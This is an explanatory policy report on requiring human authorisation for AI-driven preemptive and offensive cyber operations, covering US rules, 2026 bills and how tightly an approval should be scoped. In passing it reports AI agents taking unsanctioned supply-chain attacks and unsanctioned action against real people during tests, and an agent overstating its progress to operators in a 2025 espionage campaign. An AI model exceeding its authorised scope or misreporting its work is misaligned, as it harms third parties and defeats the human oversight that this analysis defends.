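# Requiring human authorisation for AI-driven preemptive attacks and offensive cyber operations: how the rule can be enforced

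## What it means to require human authorisation for an AI attack

Under a human authorisation rule, an artificial intelligence (AI) system may not attack until an identified person has permitted that attack and set its limits. Governments, legislators and AI companies have proposed versions of the rule for both weapons and operations in computer networks. AI can act with less outside help in networks than on a battlefield, because a drone needs an airframe, a battery and working sensors, while a cyber operation runs entirely in software. For that reason, the law professor Rain Liivoja suggests in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* that AI may have an outsized effect on cyber conflict.

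### Offence, espionage and defence

An offensive cyber operation is an action taken in someone else's computers or networks, without their consent, to disrupt, damage or manipulate them. Examples include switching off a ministry's mail server and altering the readings that a power station's sensors send to its operators. Espionage also takes place in other people's networks without their consent, but the spy copies information and leaves the systems working as before. People defending their own network act only on machines they own or have permission to run, for example by closing a gateway, repairing a flaw or isolating an infected computer.

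These categories are harder to separate in a real network than in theory. Spying and sabotage require the same access, and once an intruder has it, the difference between them may be a single command. The FBI notes in its cyber strategy that one intrusion may be a crime, an intelligence operation and a threat to national security at once.

Suppose a state's military cyber unit uses an AI agent to guard the national electricity grid. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, such as running commands on computers. One night the agent detects a server in another country probing the grid's remote-access gateways one after another. The server is also exchanging traffic with an address that the unit has linked to an earlier break-in at a utility. The agent estimates that an intrusion will begin within the hour.

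The agent could block the server's traffic and shut the gateways, which is defence. It could break into the server and copy its files to learn who is using it, which is espionage. Or it could break in and disable the server before anything reaches the grid, which is an offensive cyber operation.

Disabling the server would also be a preemptive attack, meaning one that a side makes first because it believes the other is about to attack. A preventive attack answers a more distant threat. If the agent had found only a foreign unit assembling tools it might use against the grid next year, disabling that unit's server would be preventive. The difference depends on what one side believes about the other's plans, often on little evidence. Probing of this kind can look similar whether it is done by a saboteur, a spy, a criminal or a curious researcher. The server may even belong to a hospital whose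 staff don't know that intruders are using it. Attribution, or establishing who is behind a computer, an intrusion or an attack, may take far longer than the hour in the agent's forecast.

Lawyers disagree on whether disabling the server would be an "attack". The law of armed conflict defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and Liivoja sets out how broadly different states and experts apply that definition to cyber operations. On the narrowest openly supported reading, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage physical objects. A second reading adds loss of function that requires replacing physical parts. A broader one includes any operation that disables the target system, even without physical damage, and the broadest extends to corrupting or destroying data. If the agent only stops the foreign server, and its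 owner can restore it from a backup the next morning, the operation is not an attack under the two narrowest readings. A rule on human authorisation that used the legal term could therefore exclude such an operation. It is safer for the rule to cover any disruption, damage or manipulation of someone else's system without consent.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of detecting, deciding and acting. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* gives the standard definitions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks without anyone approving the attack or watching to stop it.

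In the grid example, an agent with an officer in the loop prepares the strike on the server and waits for the officer's approval. An agent with an officer on the loop starts the strike itself, and the officer can call it off until it finishes. Only the first arrangement meets the definition of human authorisation, because being able to stop an attack is not the same as permitting it.

War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a writer who worked in the US Department of Defense office that revised its directive on autonomous weapons, argues that it may be time to drop terms such as "human in the loop" because they confuse people. It says many officials wrongly believe that the directive requires a human in the loop for every use of force. "In the loop" also doesn't specify how much the person approved. An officer who approves "disable this server tonight" is in the loop, but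 on a loose reading, so is one who approves "deal with threats to the grid this month". The Cipher Brief's article, which draws on Ukraine's experience with drones, adds that an approval step can formally remain in place even when there are more targets than any operator can review.

### What AI agents can do in 2026

In a 2016 contest, programs found, repaired and exploited software flaws without human help, but only for a fixed set of file formats and types of flaw (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026, *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*). By late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, a coding agent from the US company Anthropic, against roughly thirty targets around the world. The group automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

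The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In spring 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a range named "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to the grid example. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical equipment. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model began with a foothold inside.

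On 1 December 2026 AISI announced results on a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Its designers had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less and that the median cost was $168.

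AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, nobody was defending the network, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems sooner than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). It also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. These reservations are large for an attack on a bank but smaller for the grid agent, because a state unit would presumably use a model that does not refuse, and a lone hijacked server may well be unmonitored.

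### Why approval has become a practical problem

Military units already use such agents. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that his command applies AI agents to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network" (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*). For now, all of that work has a human in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes a governance board inside the command that decides which tasks an agent may go on to do unsupervised. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. No published measurement supports his figure, but it shows why the board will receive requests to allow more unsupervised work.

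The argument for loosening human authorisation requirements is speed. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, argues that as long as a person has to make the decision, the whole cycle runs at human speed, and an adversary that removes the person will be orders of magnitude faster. Some officials find this persuasive for weapons too. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that UK defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets.

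The argument is hard to answer for blocking traffic on one's own network, where seconds count and the defender can easily undo a mistake. It is much weaker for breaking into someone else's server. If an operation takes 15 hours, spending half an hour on a decision adds about 3 per cent. Some operations are quicker. The FBI has seen intrusions with ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool, go from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Half an hour would add more than a sixth to that time. This delay matters, and in the grid example it might take up half the time available, but it does not slow the operation by orders of magnitude.

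No officer can approve every step. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 79,000 a minute. Even if most of those are old text that the model reprocesses at each step, nobody could follow along. A person therefore has to approve the operation in advance, in terms precise enough for software to apply, and a mechanism that doesn't rely on that person's attention has to keep the agent within those terms.

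AI agents will not reliably seek human authorisation unaided. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they trust. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also disclosed that during one of its own routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

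Just Security's article explains why this could matter between states. It argues that decades of offensive cyber operations have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators calibrated them and could pause, redirect or abort them. No one can test that explanation directly, but if it is even partly right, an agent that strays from the foreign server into a neighbouring military network removes one of the things that has kept such operations contained.

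### The parts of a working rule

A rule that could govern the grid agent needs a defined scope, a human able to judge, a lock, an outside check, a record and a penalty.

The scope of an approval is the targets, effects, methods and period that one human authorisation permits. "Disable this server for six hours and leave its data alone" has a defined scope, unlike "keep the grid safe". Without a defined scope, one approval covers any target the agent later selects. Scope also determines the extent of delegation, which means passing the power to approve attacks to a lower rank or, through standing instructions, to a machine. A broad enough standing instruction lets the agent approve its own attacks.

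The person who approves an attack needs information, time and real freedom to refuse. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Army Times, 2026) reports that the researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. If the officer on the night shift cannot judge whether the foreign server is a threat, the officer's approval is a formality and the agent has in effect made the decision.

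A technical lock is hardware or software that prevents an attack from running unless it receives a valid approval. The approval might carry a digital signature so that a machine can check who gave it and what it covers. Without a lock, the only safeguard is that the agent follows its instructions, so a fault in the agent or an intruder who tampers with it is enough to set off an attack.

An outside check usually means that the unit must get approval from a body outside it before the operation. Just Security's article recommends a similar arrangement for the United States, with executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment before the most autonomous agents carry out high-risk operations. Without any outside check, the unit that wants to take down a server is also the only judge of whether the threat is real.

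The record should be a tamper-evident log, which lets a reader detect any later change or deletion. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already gives similar advice to organisations facing AI-driven attacks, telling them to keep their logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform. If a unit attacks without such a log, investigators cannot tell whether nobody approved the strike or someone approved it and now regrets it.

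Without a penalty, a commander who expects an intrusion within the hour has little to lose by skipping human authorisation. The penalty has to fall on people or institutions because machines incur no legal liability, as the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) points out. Commanders, however, may be held criminally liable for failing to control those under their command.

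## Existing and proposed rules, and the attacks they leave out

The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), would not stop the grid agent from disabling the foreign server. It sets conditions for building and using weapons that select their own targets, but it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Several bills introduced in 2026 would write human control of military AI into law. Judging by their texts and published summaries, only one mentions cyber operations.

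### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

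The directive's glossary doesn't define that phrase. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has lacked a clear definition, and Paul Scharre's commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023) points out that the 2023 revision left the wording unchanged. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment, but they may do so at launch, before the weapon has found anything to attack. An officer who sends an autonomous drone to hunt tanks in a valley has decided where and when to attack, but hasn't chosen any particular tank. The directive requires a person to choose the target only when the weapon is semi-autonomous.

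Some officials still misread the directive on this point. In June 2026 an unnamed defence official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The text doesn't support this, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the earlier version didn't either. Perhaps the official meant that a person always activates the weapon, but by that definition even a landmine has a human in the loop.

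The directive's most demanding part is its senior review. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers verify that the weapon will complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and will otherwise stop or return the decision to the operator. They also review its protection against tampering, its testing under realistic conditions and its legality. If the department later makes a substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets, the weapon needs a new review.

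The reviewers approve the weapon but take no part in deciding when a commander uses it or against whom. When a commander does use it, the directive requires "appropriate care" and compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the military's standing orders on when troops may use force.

Some weapons skip the senior review. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage equipment rather than people;
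- similar supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

For any other weapon, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in a case of "urgent military need".

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The directive forbids commanders from using such a weapon autonomously without specific approval. But if only policy prevents autonomous use, a commander under pressure could break the rule by changing a setting.

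The exemptions for defence apply to weapons that intercept an attack. An autonomous weapon meant to destroy missile launchers before they fire would therefore normally need the senior review. Otherwise, the directive does not distinguish between striking first and striking back.

### The cyber exclusion and the directive's legal force

Excluding cyberspace capabilities produces odd results. If the military wanted to disable the foreign server with an autonomous drone that finds and bombs the right building, the drone would need both senior approvals. A microwave weapon that burned out the server's circuits would probably be exempt from the senior review because it is a non-kinetic weapon used against equipment, but the department would still have to design it to allow for human judgment. An AI agent that wiped the server by running commands would face neither requirement. The directive does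 not explain the difference, and CSIS noted that the earlier version also exempted cyber weapons.

The directive is binding within its field. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the military departments and the combatant commands among the bodies that must follow it. But it is an internal order, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

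Softer guidance is followed less consistently. In 2021 the department sent out a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials on ten military AI projects in 2026 how they applied the tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day". Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some were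 at an early stage, and they included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, so the survey doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. It does suggest that only some projects would follow a human authorisation rule issued as a memo.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whether the rules were keeping pace with the department's plans. The department's request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, had risen from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", The Cipher Brief reports. He wanted autonomous systems that find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and a space-based interceptor that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch.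 He thought policy should account for the different levels of risk such systems carry, and should change more often.

Both examples favour his case, because a mine-hunting robot threatens few people and 90 seconds is too short to convene a meeting. But we can't conclude much from them about a weapon that searches for people, or about an agent that breaks into another country's computers.

President Trump ordered the revision on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum doesn't require the department to keep the phrase about human judgment or to end the cyber exclusion. It does require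 AI systems to be "controllable", but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a human on the loop would satisfy the definition without approving anything.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hurried revision. He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. That would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he also thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

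The 90 days ran out on 3 September. That month the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relaying the Washington Post, reported in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* that officials were still revising the directive. The department does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text remains in place.

### What the cyber commands have promised

The directive does not cover cyber operations, so the public assurances about them come from officers. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, works on both offensive and defensive operations. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* quotes him as saying "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and reports that the command is testing varying levels of human oversight. His promise rules out only tools that nobody supervises, so Cyber Command could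 keep it by having an officer "on the loop", who monitors the tool but does not authorise each attack.

Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, gave a similar assurance in August 2026: "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." His command then had 17 agent-based elements searching the department's own networks every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. He described a daily meeting where staff set the agents' guardrails and decide which risks a human must answer for. Eubank limited the assurance to "right now, today", and staff could loosen the guardrails at the next day's meeting.

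These are officials' statements about current practice, and neither officer cited a written rule that requires a person to approve each AI-driven attack. Novotny said existing military rules, rather than new AI-specific policies, govern the risk of hitting civilian systems. He told Axios that even a unit training a model to hack a whole country would know about the hospitals and schools there from the start. The existing rules limit what a cyber unit may attack, whatever tools it uses, but they don't settle whether the agent or the officer decides that a particular server is a lawful target.

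An unpublished written rule may exist. NSPM-11 also ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, and either could contain approval requirements for cyber agents. Outsiders cannot check compliance with an unpublished rule, so for the grid agent the public has to rely on the word of the officers in charge.

### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would prohibit the department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to employ lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The last prohibition adds "supervision" to the directive's undefined phrase but does not require a person to approve each strike. It is therefore weaker than MeriTalk's summary,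 which described it as a ban on lethal strikes without human authorisation.

Slotkin's bill also ties all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09 as it stood on 25 January 2023, so those standards would still apply if the department issued a looser directive. But that version excludes cyber operations, so they would remain uncovered. The Secretary of Defense could waive the limit on lethal force for a year at a time, but would have to certify to Congress that the weapon departs from its commander's intent no more often than trained humans do in equivalent conditions. That is a sensible test, although the department may have no documented human error rate for a new kind of mission.

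Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over any use of force that involves AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. It would also require records of how the military selected its targets and protect whistleblowers who report misuse. MeriTalk's summary of the bill doesn't mention cyber operations. Giving a commander ultimate authority makes clear who is responsible, but the commander can hold that authority over a hundred strikes without reviewing any of them.

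The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would direct the department to make the fullest practicable use of AI. It would also require that operators be able to monitor a system, notice unintended behaviour and switch it off by hand. The duty to keep a manual override would lapse once AI systems became about as reliable as crewed ones. Reliability is a suitable test for a ship's defensive gun, because engineers can count its failures over many trials. It is a poor test for a preemptive attack, where the most serious mistake is a wrong belief about the enemy's plans, which firing trials cannot detect.

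Among these existing and proposed rules, only Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act names cyber. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* reports that Hegseth would designate certain uses of AI as "high consequence", including nuclear missions, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber. Each would need written approval from an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Congress's defence committees would receive 15 days' notice, or in some circumstances notice within 48 hours after deployment. The department would also have to make clear which person or chain of people is accountable.

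According to Defense One, the senior official would approve uses of AI, while MeriTalk says the official would approve "high-consequence actions". If every operation needed a signature, the grid unit would have to get one from an under secretary within the hour. If one signature covered a type of use, such as "AI agents for disabling hostile servers", it could authorise hundreds of attacks that the signatory never saw. The bill had no co-sponsors when Gillibrand announced it.

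In the House of Representatives, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the bipartisan Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that it would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" weakens the rule, because having a person merely watch could satisfy it. Missile defence would be exempt. The bill would also not cover an operation to disable a server, since that isn't intentionally lethal, even if the server turned out to belong to a hospital and a patient died.

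Unlike the others, the House bill would require commanders, for five years after enactment, to verify AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. This addresses automation bias directly, because the commander has to look at something other than the machine's recommendation. But it would help only if the other source were reliable. Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. Checking an AI-generated target against the same outdated data would not have revealed such an error.

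### The defence act for fiscal 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy, is the bill most likely to pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft's AI language, which mostly follows Coons and Reed's bill but takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

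The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, it also requires that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of its target selection data and logic. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. Testing would fall to an office whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. NOTUS objects that the draft still doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The objection is fair, because the committee specified the controls a person must have without saying what the person must decide.

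The draft is firmer on nuclear weapons, prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of one. Read literally, this would still let a machine carry out a launch that a human had decided on. Slotkin's bill covers the execution of a launch instead, so on the same reading it would let a machine make the decision if a human carried it out. Gillibrand would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, which the committee left out.

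None of this was law by late October 2026. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats objected over the military action against Iran and the level of spending, not over AI. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's report on the technology provisions in the House version lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but doesn't mention a human approval requirement. The two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong guardrails in the act.

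The table compares the rules. Its entries for the bills by Schiff, Coons and Reed, Gillibrand and the House members, and for the committee draft, are based on published summaries. In those entries, "not mentioned" means not mentioned in the summaries.

| Rule | Physical attacks | Cyber attacks | Preemptive attacks | Nuclear attacks | What the human must do | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
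| Directive 3000.09 | Covered | Excluded | No separate rule | No separate rule | Have the chance to exercise "appropriate" judgment; senior officials approve certain weapons | Yes, inside the department; the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review |
| Statements by the cyber commands | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned | Not covered | Remain in or on the loop | No |
| Slotkin's bill | Lethal force by autonomous weapons | Not mentioned | No separate rule | AI may not execute a launch or detonation | Exercise "appropriate" judgment and supervision | No, a bill |
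| Schiff's bill | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Humans stay in the decision | A designated commander keeps ultimate authority | No, a bill |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI may not decide to launch | Exercise "appropriate" judgment; monitor and be able to switch off | No, a bill |
| Gillibrand's bill | Lethal targeting | Covered | Not mentioned | Limits on AI in use and targeting | A senior official approves in writing | No, a bill |
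| House bill | Intentionally lethal uses, except missile defence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Oversee, approve or be in the loop; check targets against a non-AI source for five years | No, a bill |
| Senate committee draft | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI may not decide to launch or detonate | Exercise "appropriate" judgment; be able to supervise and intervene | Not law as of 22 October 2026 |

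The table's column on preemptive attacks has the fewest entries. A first strike with a covered weapon has to meet the same conditions as any other attack, even though a mistaken first strike could start a war. Preemptive cyber attacks are largely uncovered, both because they are preemptive and because they are cyber operations. Of the measures in the table, only Gillibrand's bill would impose a legal requirement on them.

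### The British and NATO debate

Britain requires that humans always choose the targets, but officials are considering lifting that requirement. US Directive 3000.09 has never required this for autonomous weapons, so a British relaxation would bring the two countries' rules closer together. Other NATO members are having the same debate, according to Semafor's summary of Financial Times reporting.

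One British official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". A more practical reason comes from Ukraine, where Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Nobody can then approve the final attack, but a drone that can select its own target may still complete the mission. A force that requires human choice until the last moment loses those drones to jamming.

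A senior US special operations officer urged troops to make sure that AI uses violence "only where we intend it". Gallego's warning about friendly fire applies to any alliance whose forces share a battlefield. Adevărul reports that at the September talks in Geneva, the United States and Russia got a human check of targets taken out of a draft international text. Responding to the talks, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch fears more harm to civilians and less accountability.

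The argument from adversaries is weaker than it sounds. An enemy may gain speed by removing the human, but an enemy that accepts more mistakes also kills more of its own troops and nearby civilians, and Britain need not copy that. Jamming is a better argument, but it can be dealt with without giving up human choice. A commander can choose the target, area and time limit before the link fails, and the drone can abort if it finds no match. An AI agent that has broken into a foreign network can usually still reach its operators, so jamming gives little reason to let it choose its own targets. The exception is an agent sent into a network with no outside connection. Like the jammed drone, it has only the approval it was given at the start.

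## How much a single approval may cover

Almost every attack can be traced to some human approval. In the grid example, an officer might approve one command on the foreign server, the whole operation against that server, operations against every machine on its network, or a months-long campaign against whoever is probing the grid. In each case the unit can truthfully report that a human authorised the strike. But approving a single command leaves the agent nothing to decide, while approving a campaign lets it choose the targets, the timing and what damage to do.

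Legal wording often leaves open how many attacks one authorisation may cover. For example, the US statute on military cyber operations permits them "when appropriately authorized to do so", and that phrase alone sets no limit on the number.

### An approval as a list

A checkable approval specifies six things: who approves, which targets, which effects, which methods, for how long, and when to stop. It covers an action only if the action meets all six. Disabling the right server a day after the approval expires falls outside it, and so does disabling the server on time with code that spreads to other machines. An action must also count as outside the approval if the agent can't tell whether it meets one of the six, because otherwise the agent would be allowed to do more when it knew less.

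Military lawyers already ask for much of this information. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, Ney (2020), then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, sets out what the department's lawyers ask the planners of an operation. The questions cover the objective, where the target is and what it is used for, how the unit will get in, what effects the operation will cause, and whether those effects will reach civilians or public services. They don't cover how long the operation may last or what should end it. A human team can be expected to check back if the plan stops making sense, but an agent needs the time limit and the stopping conditions in writing. The planners' answers describe only what they intend, and become limits only if the approval repeats them.

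Suppose the commander of the grid unit is choosing between two approvals.

| Item | Narrow approval | Wide approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The unit's commander, by name | The unit's commander, by name |
| Targets | The foreign server that is probing the gateways | Any system that threatens the grid |
| Effects | The server stops sending traffic; its data stays intact and its owner can restart it | Whatever ends the threat |
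| Methods | Commands run on that server only; no code that spreads | Any the unit has |
| Period | 02:00 to 08:00 tonight | Thirty days |
| When to stop | The server turns out to support a hospital or another civilian service, the probing ends, or the commander calls it off | The commander calls it off |

Both approvals let the agent disable the server at 02:20. If it finds patient records there first, it has to stop under the narrow approval but may carry on under the wide one. At 03:00 the same probing starts from a second server in another country. Under either approval, the agent may block that traffic at the grid's own gateways, because that is defence. The narrow approval requires it to ask before touching the second server, but the wide one lets it disable that server and any others that follow. The wide approval also lets it wipe the disks so that the intruders can't return.

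Three weeks later the agent finds a foreign unit's machine holding tools that might be used against the grid next year. The wide approval arguably covers that machine too. The commander gave that approval when an intrusion was expected within the hour, but the agent could now use it for a preventive attack that nobody has considered.

A list can still fail if software checks each action against it separately. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, points out that a sequence of steps can cause harm even when each step looks permissible. If an approval covered "any server that probes the gateways", disabling one server might inconvenience a few of a hosting company's customers, while disabling forty might take a town's services offline. The approval therefore also needs to limit totals, such as the number of machines the agent may disable in one night.

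### The espionage campaign of 2025

A loose rule might demand little human involvement, as a Chinese state-sponsored operation against roughly thirty targets shows. Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the human operators selected the targets. Anthropic estimates that they then stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. They decided whether to go from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins to get further, and which data to take at the end.

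Between those decisions the AI worked alone for hours. In one example from the report, it worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, covering data extraction, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. Its data would not have included planning meetings or work with other tools, so people may have done more than the estimates suggest.

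The group was copying information, so a rule on offensive cyber operations would not have applied. But a unit could divide the work in the same way, with the last decision being which systems to disable. If the rule said only that "a human must authorise each operation", that unit would comply, because a person had selected every target and approved every break-in.

The six items would show how much the unit had left open. "This company" is a loose description of a target, since a company may have thousands of machines. In the 2025 campaign, the AI mostly chose for itself which machines to explore, though the operators kept approval over access to particularly sensitive systems. Anthropic doesn't report any limits the operators set on how long the AI could run or when it had to stop. The operators also relied on the AI's own accounts of its progress, which were frequently overstated.

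### The Zaporizhzhia strike

In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The drone reportedly had no link to an operator, so the last human decision would have been to launch it.

Accounts differ on what that decision covered. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station and so "selected a target category, not a victim". Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* describes a wider approval, in which the operators only sent the drone towards the area and its AI reportedly selected the object to attack.

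Both are opinion pieces that draw on reporting by the New York Times, and the findings come from Ukrainian investigators and from experts who examined the wreckage. Wreckage can show that a drone carried an Nvidia chip and had no parts for remote piloting, but it is weaker evidence of what the operators had ordered. Neither piece cites the operators or the Russian authorities. The evidence that the drone had no remote-piloting link is therefore stronger than the evidence of who or what selected the target.

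On either account, a Russian commander could say that a human had authorised the attack. If the operators approved only an area, they left the choice of target to the drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, so if the operators approved the tanks, a navigation error may have caused the deaths. In that case a more exact target would not have saved those people, but an order to abort if the drone left its planned path might have. A precise approval also does not make an attack lawful, since operators have no right to destroy a civilian fuel tank even if they specify it to the nearest metre.

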